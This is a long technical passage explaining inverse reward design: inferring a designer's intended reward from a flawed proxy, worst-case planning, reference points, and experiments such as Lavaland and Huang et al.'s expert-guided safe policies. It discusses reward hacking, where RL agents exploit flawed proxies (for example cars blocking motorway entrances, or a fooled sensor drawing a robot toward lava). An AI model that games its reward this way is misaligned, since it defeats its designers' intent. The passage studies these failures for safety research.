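This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training world, then infers the reward as if an expert had given it $\beta$ demonstrations with the resulting feature totals. More trust in Alice means a larger $\beta$. In the two-route example, this gives the same posterior as the exact calculation for any $\beta$, but the two posteriors can differ when the map allows runs that no available proxy would produce.

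The robot also has to guess which proxies Alice was choosing among. If it wrongly believed that she could only write formulas with −1 for grass, it would learn nothing from her choice, and the grass probability would stay at 50%. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes of this kind for feedback such as demonstrations and corrections. Some are harmless on average, while others change the inferred reward and the resulting performance.

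### What the candidate rewards leave out

The robot in the example considers a lava penalty only because its prior includes one. If the prior had allowed only 0 and +10 as rewards for lava, the robot would not have considered a penalty, however many lava-free training maps there were, and even a worst-case planner would have treated lava as harmless.

Linear rewards can also rule out the right answer in a less obvious way, as with the earlier robot whose features are colour values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava pure red and the target pure yellow. Yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the colour values gives the target the reward of lava plus the reward of grass. If Alice wants to penalise both, the target gets a larger penalty than either. No weighting is right, but the posterior still divides a total probability of 1 among them. More evidence would only make the robot more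 confident in the wrong weightings that fit best.

Linear rewards are still used, and one response is to choose the features more carefully. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) help a person turn a list of basic objectives into measurable outcomes before fitting any weights. They then keep a region of weights consistent with the person's stated preferences and narrow it with further comparisons, without relying on a designer's first attempt at a formula.

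### Designers who have a different environment in mind

The inference also requires the robot to know which environment Alice was thinking of. If it believed her training map contained lava, it would take the zero she assigned to lava as a sign that she doesn't mind it.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated a similar mistake with a speaker who advises a listener on picking mushrooms. The speaker thinks only about the patch in front of them, but the listener assumes that the advice covers later patches too. As a result, the listener generalises too far and does worse than one who takes the advice literally. A listener who infers how far ahead the speaker is thinking, together with the reward, avoids this loss but draws more cautious conclusions.

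A designer can also misunderstand how the environment works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mixes them up, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward that works in both the designer's model of the world and the real one, in which case inverse reward design would have no true reward to infer. The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for being in the safe state would have worked however they were wired. But designers often reward intermediate steps, so the objection applies to many real reward functions.

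Their experiment is weaker evidence than the argument because they tested a version of inverse reward design that skipped the posterior, and so left out the original method's uncertainty and any caution based on it. This version gave a high reward to every state the user might want visited and a negative one to every state the user might want avoided, then planned for that single reward. On grid worlds where the human's model was partly wrong, it violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, depending on the task and grid size.

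Finally, the model assumes that Alice knows what she wants even if she can't write it down. But people who write rewards may be working for someone else, a situation that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied with 11 practitioners. A designer in that situation could also misunderstand what the other person wants.

### Errors that designers share

The 2017 model assumes that designers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones and are not biased towards any particular kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they planned studies with human subjects and more sophisticated error models.

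In the closest study of real designers, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write rewards for a small grid world. The agent must drink before it can eat, and its aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The locations changed with each new agent a participant trained, so some people may never have seen the hardest layout.

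Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, and the method does assume that a formula can work in some layouts and fail in others. But their interviews also showed that most participants ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned numbers in that order, and only 30% talked about how rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

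An error like this leads the robot to the wrong conclusion. The robot works out that the proxy produces endless drinking in training, assumes that the designer chose it because the result was good, and concludes that the designer wants endless drinking. A lower $\beta$ makes the robot less sure of this but doesn't help it infer that food matters. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, likewise found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are independent accidents.

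### Tests on rewards and advice from people

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applied the 2017 observation model to rewards written by people. Thirty participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid-world maps. They wrote one reward for all five maps and a separate reward for each map. The inference combined the separate rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. The separate rewards took less time and led to lower regret on 100 new maps. A second study, with 60 participants and a robot arm, gave similar results.

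Another comparison in the grid-world study isolates the effect of the inference. The researchers took the single reward that each person had written for all five maps, then planned once with that reward taken literally and once with the posterior mean inferred from it. The posterior mean had lower regret, so the inference can improve on what people write even without worst-case planning. However, the researchers showed participants the desired path, so nobody had to decide what good behaviour was, and did not report whether people's errors followed the exponential pattern that the model assumes.

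Regret was also lower on maps where fewer weightings produced the desired path, as the theory would suggest, because success on such a map rules out more weightings. In the two-route example, a second map like the first would raise the probability that Alice dislikes grass from 88% to 98%, but it would not change the estimate of the lava weight.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) checked the designer model more directly in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They had 99 people advise tourists on picking mushrooms. Participants could name a mushroom to pick or state the value of one feature, such as +1 for spots. A model listener treated each message as a proxy reward and inferred what the speaker wanted. The researchers tried $\beta$ values from 1 to 10, and 3 worked best. The best such listener averaged 0.94 points on future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages literally.

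Two of the results fit the model less well. The model predicts that people will exaggerate when this leads to better choices, by claiming +2 for a feature worth +1, but participants regularly preferred the true value. And most of the gain from inference came from messages naming a mushroom. Inference added less for statements about a feature's value, which are much closer to a written reward. If people tend to mean the numbers they give, a robot that ignores Alice's −10 for lava because it made no difference in training discards good information.

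### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now treat many kinds of human input, not only written rewards, as choices among alternatives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) put demonstrations, corrections, attempts to switch a robot off and proxy rewards into one framework, each with its own set of options and a $\beta$. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this framework for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, but not written proxy rewards.

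Recent work on flawed proxies tends to keep the premise of inverse reward design but replace its inference method. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) object that the 2017 method needs a proxy that already produces near-optimal behaviour, which the proxies in their test environments don't. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead cars to block motorway entrances. Under inverse reward design, such behaviour in training would count as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their method, people instead compare runs from the proxy's policy with runs from a safe reference policy, and the system learns a correction to add to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. The designer supplies one reward function and no prior over rewards, but the result is also a single reward function,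 so a cautious planner has no set of alternatives to consider.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the set of rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, so the method doesn't need a model of how the designer chose the proxy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) covers both written proxies and proxies that a system learns from people's choices. It models the proxy as a random function that is independent of the environment once the true reward is known. An agent using inverse reward design would need more information about where a learned proxy came from. The natural counterpart to Alice's training map would be the situations that people were choosing between. Outside those situations, the agent would have the same reason to doubt the learned reward as the robot has to doubt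 Alice's zero for lava.

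## Worst-case planning in the Lavaland experiments

A robot that doubts the zero reward Alice gave lava may still drive into the lava unless its planning rule takes that doubt into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maximin planning to do this and tested it on Lavaland, a set of grid maps in which lava appears only after training.

### Planning against the worst sampled reward

The posterior can cover infinitely many weightings, so the robot draws a sample $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from it and uses the sample as its reward set. It then looks for the best trajectory $\xi$, meaning one complete path through the test map. With $\phi(\xi)$ for the feature totals along the path, the trajectory-wide rule is

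$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

The robot scores the whole path under each sampled weighting and keeps the lowest total. The per-step rule instead takes the lowest score afresh at every step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

The per-step rule is more cautious than the trajectory-wide rule. In the game against an imaginary opponent, the trajectory-wide rule makes the opponent choose one weighting for the whole path. The per-step rule lets the opponent switch weightings at every step, so the opponent can always do at least as much damage.

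Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of red ground and one of blue, both new to the robot. The detour takes 12 steps over familiar dirt. The robot has drawn two weightings. One subtracts an extra 5 points for red and nothing extra for blue, and the other does the reverse.

| Route | Score under weighting 1 | Score under weighting 2 | Trajectory-wide minimum | Sum of per-step minima |
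|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −9 | −9 | −9 | −14 |
| Detour | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The trajectory-wide rule picks the short route and the per-step rule picks the detour. The −14 combines the penalty for red from one weighting with the penalty for blue from the other, although neither weighting penalises both. If the two weightings cover everything plausible, the per-step rule wastes 3 points. But if red and blue could both be bad, and the robot didn't draw a weighting that penalises both, the detour may be the better choice.

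The per-step rule is also easier to compute. The robot gives every square its lowest sampled value and then plans as usual with that single reward function. The trajectory-wide minimum can't be split into a reward for each square, so planning with it requires something like the linear program in LPAL.

### Why the per-step rule needs fewer samples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two rules before their main experiment, and the per-step rule did much better. They suspect this is because the sampled weightings only approximate the posterior. The per-step rule works if, for each bad terrain, at least one sampled weighting penalises it, whereas the trajectory-wide rule needs a single weighting that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

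The difference can be large. Suppose a map has four unfamiliar terrains and the robot draws ten weightings, with each terrain having an independent one-in-three chance of being bad in each weighting. There is a 93% chance that all four terrains are bad in at least one weighting each, but only a 12% chance that at least one weighting makes all four bad at once.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison varied the planning rules, not the number of samples, so it did not test the explanation. On maps where lava is the only new terrain, the explanation also requires the samples to disagree about familiar terrain. If they agreed about dirt, grass and the target, the two rules would give every path the same score, and the trajectory-wide rule could not do worse.

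The number of samples affects how cautious the robot is under either rule. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) links the trajectory-wide rule to value at risk, the score that a policy falls below in only a chosen small share of cases. On average, the lowest of 9 sampled scores falls at the 10th percentile of the distribution, and the lowest of 99 falls at the 1st. Drawing more samples to make the inference more accurate therefore also makes the robot more pessimistic.

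### Why the zero point matters

Both rules compare a score under one weighting with a score under another, so they depend on where zero falls under each weighting. In the delivery example, the robot's second feature was 1 if the route crossed the strip of unfamiliar ground and 0 if it didn't. A programmer could have recorded 0 for crossing and −1 for not crossing. The information is the same, but reward B gives this feature a weight of −30, so the new coding adds 30 points to every route under B and nothing under A.

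| Coding of the strip | Shortcut under A | Shortcut under B | Detour under A | Detour under B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if crossed, 0 if not | 10 | −20 | 4 | 4 | Detour |
| 0 if crossed, −1 if not | 10 | 10 | 4 | 34 | Shortcut |

Reward B still makes the detour 24 points better than the shortcut, but maximin now chooses the shortcut, because its lowest score is 10 and the detour's is 4. Expected reward favors the shortcut under both codings, by 7 to 4 under the old one and by 10 to 7 under the new one.

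Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the coding gives one of two options a value of zero on every feature. That option then scores zero under every weighting, so the robot will choose it unless the other option is better under every sampled weighting. An arbitrary decision about how to record the features can therefore determine what a cautious robot does.

Inference can't determine where the zero should be, because adding the same amount to every run's reward leaves the posterior unchanged. Hadfield-Menell suggests in his thesis that this wouldn't matter with perfect inference, since the shifts would cancel out across the posterior, and that the problem comes from approximate sampling. The delivery example casts doubt on this, because the robot there has both candidate rewards and their exact probabilities, and the coding still changes its choice.

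The remedy is to subtract a reference score $c_i$ from each weighting before comparing them:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ \left[w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i\right]$$

If changing the coding adds 30 points to every score under B, it also adds 30 to B's reference score, and the two cancel. The remaining question is what to use as the reference.

### Three reference points and what each falls back on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for the reward. The simplest is the initial state, whose reward they fix at zero under every weighting. When the sampled weightings disagree strongly about everything else, staying there guarantees a score of zero, so the robot stays or tries to.

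For the baseline, they also tried the feature totals the robot would have collected in training under Alice's proxy. A path that matches those totals scores zero under every weighting, so the robot falls back on reproducing its training behaviour. Hadfield-Menell compares this to adversarial imitation learning. The method has the same form as Syed and Schapire's game, with the robot's training behaviour under the proxy in place of the expert's behaviour.

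The last reference score is the log of a normalising constant:

$$c_i = \log \int_{\xi} \exp\left(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi$$

Subtracting this constant turns a path's score into the log of the probability that an approximately optimal agent with weighting $w_i$ would take that path. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every weighting, without needing a fixed fallback behaviour. In the delivery example, which has only two routes, the shortcut's lowest score becomes about −24 and the detour's about −6. These are roughly the negatives of the largest regrets in the earlier table, because the log of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest exponent. The match is less close on a map with many paths, because the constant also grows with the number of good paths.

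The training feature totals worked best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it took in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists reference features and both kinds of minimum among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

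### The Lavaland maps

Lavaland has four terrains: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The map generator makes neighbouring squares more likely to match, and it penalises maps that deviate from these proportions so that every test map has a similar amount of lava.

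In the side-effect version, the robot has one feature for each terrain, including lava. Alice's proxy trades off path length against time on grass. As in the two-route example, the posterior does not determine the weight on lava.

The reward-hacking version gives the robot two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors agree throughout training. On the test map, one sensor registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the first sensor.

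Training can't show how to divide the reward between two sensors that always agree. For example, if the target is worth 10 points and grass −1, any split of those amounts between the sensors produces the same training behaviour.

| Where the weight lies | Real target | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| All on the fooled sensor | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each sensor | 10 | 4.5 |
| All on the other sensor | 10 | −1 |

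The real target is worth 10 under every split because both sensors recognise it. The lava's lowest value is −1, so a worst-case planner prefers the real target. A robot that planned with the lava's average value, 4.5, would choose the lava if it were at least six steps closer than the real target. The worst-case planner avoids the lava only because its sensors disagree, as none of these splits gives lava a disastrous value.

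Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the proxies for both versions uniformly at random, even though the inference assumes that Alice picked a proxy because it worked well in training. The two versions can therefore show whether the robot avoids terrain it learned nothing about in training, but they are a poor test of whether it can work out what a designer wants.

### Terrain that the robot can't identify

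A designer who forgets lava wouldn't build a lava detector, so giving the robot a lava feature is unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and add a harder test in which the robot never sees the terrain type. Instead it gets 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain.

Alice wants a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She can specify this in two ways. With raw observations, she takes 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and uses linear regression to find which weighted sum of the 50 numbers best predicts the reward. With classifier features, she trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigns these rewards to the labels.

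A robot that follows the regression literally gives lava whatever value the formula happens to produce. The three familiar terrains determine the reward for only three average patterns of numbers, so many different settings of the 50 weights fit them. Lava has a different pattern, so weightings that give the same rewards to dirt, grass and the target can give very different rewards to lava. The cautious robot can therefore notice that its sampled rewards differ on the lava squares, even if it doesn't recognise lava.

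### How often the robot touched lava

The main experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava square. It compared a literal robot, which optimised the proxy as written, with cautious robots that used one of the two approximations to the posterior. In the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, the cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the rates in bar charts, without percentages in the text.

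With raw observations the results were much the same, so the cautious robot did not need a lava feature. With classifier features every method did much worse. The classifier has only three labels, so it must label each lava square as dirt, grass or target. A single lava square mislabelled as the target can attract a literal robot. If a map had five lava squares and the classifier independently labelled each one as a target a third of the time, the chance of at least one false target would be 87%.

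The classifier creates a different difficulty for the cautious robot, which has to explain its training behaviour with a linear reward even though that behaviour depends on labels that are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. It must find a weighting that fits and also work out which other weightings fit equally well. With raw observations the proxy is linear, so a fit is much easier to find. The classifier result is the more worrying of the two because many practical systems pass their sensor data through a classifier before computing a reward.

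Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six planners, which combined two kinds of minimum with three reference points, on the side-effect and reward-hacking features and picked the best. They then used the same features in the easier versions of the main experiment, so the rates there probably make the method look slightly better than it is. This objection applies less to the hidden-terrain versions, which played no part in the choice.

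One conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended acceptance but wanted to see the method applied to a real-world problem with a reward from a person. Another noted that the paper showed an improvement over the literal robot using a selected risk-averse planner, and asked what the error bars represented.

### How much of the caution comes from the planner

The cautious robots infer a posterior and plan for the worst case, while the literal robot does neither, so the main experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Including a robot that inferred the posterior but planned with its average would have separated them.

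In a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah credited risk-averse planning with keeping the robot away from lava, because the expected reward of a lava tile is still zero.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the missing comparison on a small grid, changing the planning rule while keeping the posterior the same. An apprentice knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one on the quickest route to the goal. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the apprentice plans with the average reward, the route through the tile is worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2, so it goes through. If it instead maximises the average minus two standard deviations, the value of the route through the tile drops to 2.7 and it goes round. The result covers only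 one choice on one map, and the second rule is not maximin, but the result agrees with Shah's account of where the caution comes from.

A robot that plans for the worst still needs inference, because without it the robot would have no reason to treat dirt differently from lava. The posterior limits the robot's caution to terrain whose reward the training map left uncertain.

### What a count of lava squares leaves out

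Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored the robot in Lavaland by counting contact with lava. They reported neither how long its paths were nor how often it reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Because they knew the true reward, they could have scored every path by it and shown how much reward the robot lost by taking detours. They said they counted lava contact because a conservative robot should plan to avoid any kind of square it has never seen, and the count does measure that.

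*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used similar maps, each a 5-by-5 grid with one lava square and one goal. A run ends at either square or after 50 steps. The study reports the percentage of maps the agent solves and the percentage that end in lava. Both matter, because an agent that stood still would never reach the lava but would also solve no maps. The study treats running out of time as an acceptable failure and reaching the lava as an unacceptable one.

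### Lava or a pot of gold

Unfamiliar terrain was always bad in Lavaland, so avoiding it could only help the score. The robot would also avoid the pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, because it has no information to distinguish gold from lava.

How much this matters depends on how often new things are bad. Suppose the robot loses 2 points by going round the square. Compared with crossing it, going round gains 8 points if the square holds lava worth −10 and loses 12 if it holds gold worth +10. Over many maps, a robot that always goes round scores higher than one that always crosses only if lava turns up on more than 60% of them, and in Lavaland it turns up on all of them.

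A defender of the worst-case rule could reply that hitting lava is worse than missing gold, because lava destroys the robot, while missing a pot of gold loses one opportunity. If lava is worth −100 instead of −10, going round it saves 98 points, and always going round gives a higher average score if lava appears on more than about 11% of the maps. This is a good argument for caution around some hazards, but it depends on how likely lava is, which maximin ignores.

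Caution can also prevent the robot from learning. If it always avoids the square, it never finds out what is there and will make the same detour next time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would have to use its posterior to ask the designer further questions.

### When every route crosses unfamiliar ground

The Lavaland robot could usually find a path over familiar terrain. Suppose instead that a band of unfamiliar ground runs right across the map, between the robot and its target. The robot has three options:

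- a short crossing of 6 steps, with 2 squares of unfamiliar ground;
- a long crossing of 10 steps, with 1 square of unfamiliar ground;
- staying put, which costs nothing and earns nothing.

The robot loses 1 point for each step. In its samples, the target is worth 18 or 40 points and each unfamiliar square is worth −10, 0 or +10, in every combination. In training, the robot reached the target in 8 steps over familiar ground. The table gives each option's lowest score under the trajectory-wide rule.

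| Reference point | Short crossing | Long crossing | Staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −8 | −2 | 0 | Staying put |
| Training feature totals | −18 | −12 | −32 | Long crossing |
| Log normalising constant | about −8 | about −14 | about −54 | Short crossing |

Every row uses the same samples and planning rule, but the robot behaves differently in each. With the initial state as the reference, it stays put because either crossing could leave it worse off than not moving. With the training totals as the reference, staying put means losing a target that the robot reached in training and that may be worth 40 points, so it crosses where it meets the least unfamiliar ground. With the log normalising constant as the reference, the long crossing looks worse than the short one because the unfamiliar ground might be gold, in which case the robot would have crossed too little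 of it.

Staying put would score best of the three choices on a count of lava squares, even if the ground turned out to be harmless. The success of the training totals in Lavaland is also weak evidence that they would work on a map like this, because that success depended on the robot being able to find a path much like its old ones.

The lowest value in the prior, which someone has to choose for a terrain that nobody has thought of, matters as much as the reference point. With the initial state as the reference, the robot stays put when an unfamiliar square could be worth as little as −10. If the lowest plausible value were −5, it would take the long crossing, which would have a worst-case score of 3 points, compared with 2 for the short one. If the lowest value were −2, it would take the short crossing, which would have a worst-case score of 8 points, compared with 6 for the long one.

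The agent that michaelcohen designed with Marcus Hutter can instead hand the decision to a human mentor. It gathers its most probable models of the world, including how rewards arise, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level $\beta$. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models, then estimates the reward the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the policy's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the agent defers. At the band of unfamiliar ground, it could let the mentor decide whether to cross, then learn from the result.

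michaelcohen reports proofs that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, provided the true environment is among its models. With a high enough $\beta$, it will also probably never cause a given kind of event that the mentor has not caused before. But the agent is far too demanding to compute, and michaelcohen is unsure how useful it would be at a level of pessimism high enough to be safe. An agent that is pessimistic enough may end up deferring every time.

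## Planning against every reward an expert's behaviour allows

The Lavaland robot and michaelcohen's agent both need probabilities, but the agent that Huang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) does not. It observes an expert, keeps every reward weighting under which the expert did nearly as well as possible, and plans for the worst of those. Huang and colleagues argue that this is more robust than inverse reward design because it assumes no distribution over rewards. The drawback is that an unlikely weighting counts as much as a likely one.

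### Rewards that fit a nearly optimal expert

A weighting $w$ is consistent with the expert if

$$w \cdot \mu_E \ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\, w \cdot \mu(\pi) - \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the number of points by which the expert might fall short of the best policy. All weights must lie between −1 and 1, and all features between 0 and 1. A designer can also add constraints directly, such as requiring a certain policy to earn at least 50 points.

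Several experts can contribute, each with their own $\varepsilon$. They may work in different environments, as long as the features and the true weights are the same. The agent keeps only the weightings that are consistent with every expert's behaviour, then plans in an environment that may be new to all the experts.

### A safe 90 or a possible 100

A small example shows how this rule differs from Syed and Schapire's. A gridworld has two routes and two basic rewards, and the true reward is some weighted average of those rewards. The expert takes the top route.

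| Route | First reward | Second reward | Lowest score | Worst margin over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

With $\varepsilon = 25$, both rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour, because the expert's route is the best under the first reward and 20 points short of the best under the second. An apprentice that must never do worse than the expert takes the top route, because the bottom route scores 10 points less than the expert under the first reward. An agent that maximises its lowest score takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 points instead of 70.

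In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer could not see why apprenticeship learning wouldn't return the same policy. In this example, the only difference is that the margin-over-expert game subtracts the expert's score, while Huang and colleagues subtract nothing. Because they subtract nothing, a shift in one reward's zero point can change their agent's choice, as in the delivery example. If both routes earned 30 more points under the second reward, the agent would switch to the top route.

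The agent also can't gain much in the expert's own environment. No policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$ under the consistent reward that gives the expert its lowest score, so no policy's lowest score can exceed the expert's by more than $\varepsilon$. The method can help more in a new environment, where copying the expert may not be possible.

### Testing one weighting at a time

Writing out the whole reward set would require a constraint for every policy, so Huang and colleagues test one weighting at a time. The agent solves an ordinary planning problem for that weighting and compares the best score with the expert's. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the weighting is consistent with the expert's behaviour. Otherwise, the test returns an inequality that this weighting violates and every consistent weighting satisfies.

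Suppose $\varepsilon$ were 10 in the two-route example. The second reward would fail the test, because the bottom route beats the expert's by 20 points under it. If the true reward puts a share $p$ of the weight on the first reward and the rest on the second, the bottom route leads by $20 - 30p$. The test therefore returns the inequality $20 - 30p \le 10$, or $p \ge 1/3$, which rules out a third of the candidates.

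The ellipsoid method uses these inequalities to narrow a search. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain every candidate, and tests the centre. If the centre fails, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid that violates the inequality, fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest and tests again. It stops when a point passes or when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The agent can use this search to find the worst consistent weighting for a given policy. A similar search checks whether any policy could collect a given list of feature totals. Huang and colleagues prove that the two searches together find the exact maximin policy, usually a lottery over several policies, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes a planner that solves each MDP exactly, also in polynomial time. In practice the method is slow because it runs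 one search inside another.

Their faster algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, plays the game against the imaginary opponent in rounds:

1. The agent adds up the opponent's past weightings, adds random noise, and finds the best policy for the total.
2. The opponent adds up the feature totals of the agent's past policies, adds random noise, and picks the consistent weighting that gives the result the lowest score.
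3. After $T$ rounds, the agent draws one of its $T$ policies at random and follows it.

The noise makes each side harder to exploit. MWAL's multiplicative weights would be impractical here because they require storing a number for each of the opponent's basic options. In Syed and Schapire's game, the opponent has one option per feature, but here it has one for every corner of the reward set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

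With probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, the final policy's lowest score falls short of the maximin value by at most

$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. As with MWAL, the bound is probably far too pessimistic. With 25 features and 95% probability, it takes about 73 million rounds to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 point. In a trial with 25 features on a 50-by-50 grid, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

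### Four terrains in the demonstration, five in the test

In the first experiment, the expert works on a 10-by-10 grid with four terrains in equal shares. In the reported results, each step loses 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.1 points, depending on the terrain, and the target is worth 10. The agent then plans on a 50-by-50 grid where a fifth terrain, coloured red, covers 20% of the map. Huang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 and the discount factor to 0.95.

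Over 100 runs, the agent never entered red terrain, and it divided its time among the other terrains much as the expert did. In a version where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the agent also kept away from the edges of red areas and only occasionally ended up in one.

The agent would avoid any unseen terrain in the same way. No policy can collect any red in the demonstration, so the weight on red has no effect on the consistency test, and every value from −1 to 1 passes, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. On the new grid, the amount of red a policy collects is never negative, so the worst weight is always −1. This lower limit determines how far the agent will go to avoid red. Without discounting, it would cross up to nine squares of the terrain with the smallest penalty to avoid one square of red, but only two if the limit were −0.3.

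The planner also assumes the worst about terrain that the expert could have entered but didn't, because lowering that terrain's weight never makes the expert look worse. An expert can therefore show that a feature is safe only by using it.

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over the rewards that fit the expert, because they consider worst-case methods potentially too conservative. Averaging treats unfamiliar states very differently from those methods. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, the averaged reward is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. In a state missing from the demonstrations, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. With five actions that is 0.2, so any action in an unfamiliar state earns more reward than departing from the expert in a familiar one.

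Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to applying one level of caution everywhere. They argue that a self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but that a vacuuming robot faces much less risk from a new floor pattern. Huang and colleagues' method would treat the two cases alike unless the designer changed the limits on the weights.

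### Was the random baseline fair?

Huang and colleagues compared their agent with a baseline that knew the first four weights exactly and drew the fifth at random between −1 and 0. The baseline sometimes crossed red terrain, and they concluded that their agent is much safer.

The baseline agent guesses one value for red and plans as if it were correct. Half the time the value is below −0.5, which makes red the worst terrain on the map, and one time in ten it is above −0.1, which makes red the best. This shows what a confident guess can lead to, but the baseline isn't a serious alternative to worst-case planning. An agent that planned with the average of the same range would value red at −0.5, the same as the worst familiar terrain, and might well have avoided most of it. With the average of the full range from −1 to 1, it would have valued red at 0 and sought it out. The rule "never enter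 terrain that was missing from the demonstration" would also have been a useful comparison, since it too would keep the agent off the red squares.

A reviewer asked for a comparison with Syed and Schapire's method. Huang and colleagues write that a direct comparison is impossible because, as far as they know, apprenticeship learning requires the same environment for training and testing. But a designer could use the expert's feature totals as a reference point in the new grid, with a total of zero for red. The Lavaland robot did this with the totals from its own training.

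Huang and colleagues report how much time each policy spent on each terrain, and they treat avoiding red as a success without assigning red a true value. They also kept only maps where an optimal agent could reach the target under every consistent reward. This may have removed maps on which caution would have kept the agent from its goal.

### The block that turned out to be good

In the second experiment, the unfamiliar thing is good. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left and right along a track to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. Huang and colleagues added two blocks. While the cart is passing the blue block, from −1.2 to 0, it loses 2 points per step. While it is passing the yellow block, from 0.6 to 1.8, it earns an extra 2 per step. The agent is not given either value.

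| Expert | Blocks present | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue only | Over 450 | Keeps to the right, away from blue |
| B | Yellow only | Over 1,000 | Moves right, past yellow |

The agent faces both blocks. When it learned from Expert A alone, it stayed in a narrow range slightly right of centre and avoided both. Expert A had also moved to the right, but there was no yellow block there, so its behaviour doesn't show what passing yellow is worth.

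This caution meant giving up a lot of reward. A run lasts about 500 steps, so a cart that balances between the blocks earns about 500 points. Expert B earned more than 1,000 by using the yellow block, and the agent could have done the same. Huang and colleagues report where the agent's cart spent its time but not its reward, so the loss has to be inferred from the experts' scores. If the yellow block had carried a penalty of 2 points per step instead, avoiding it would have been right.

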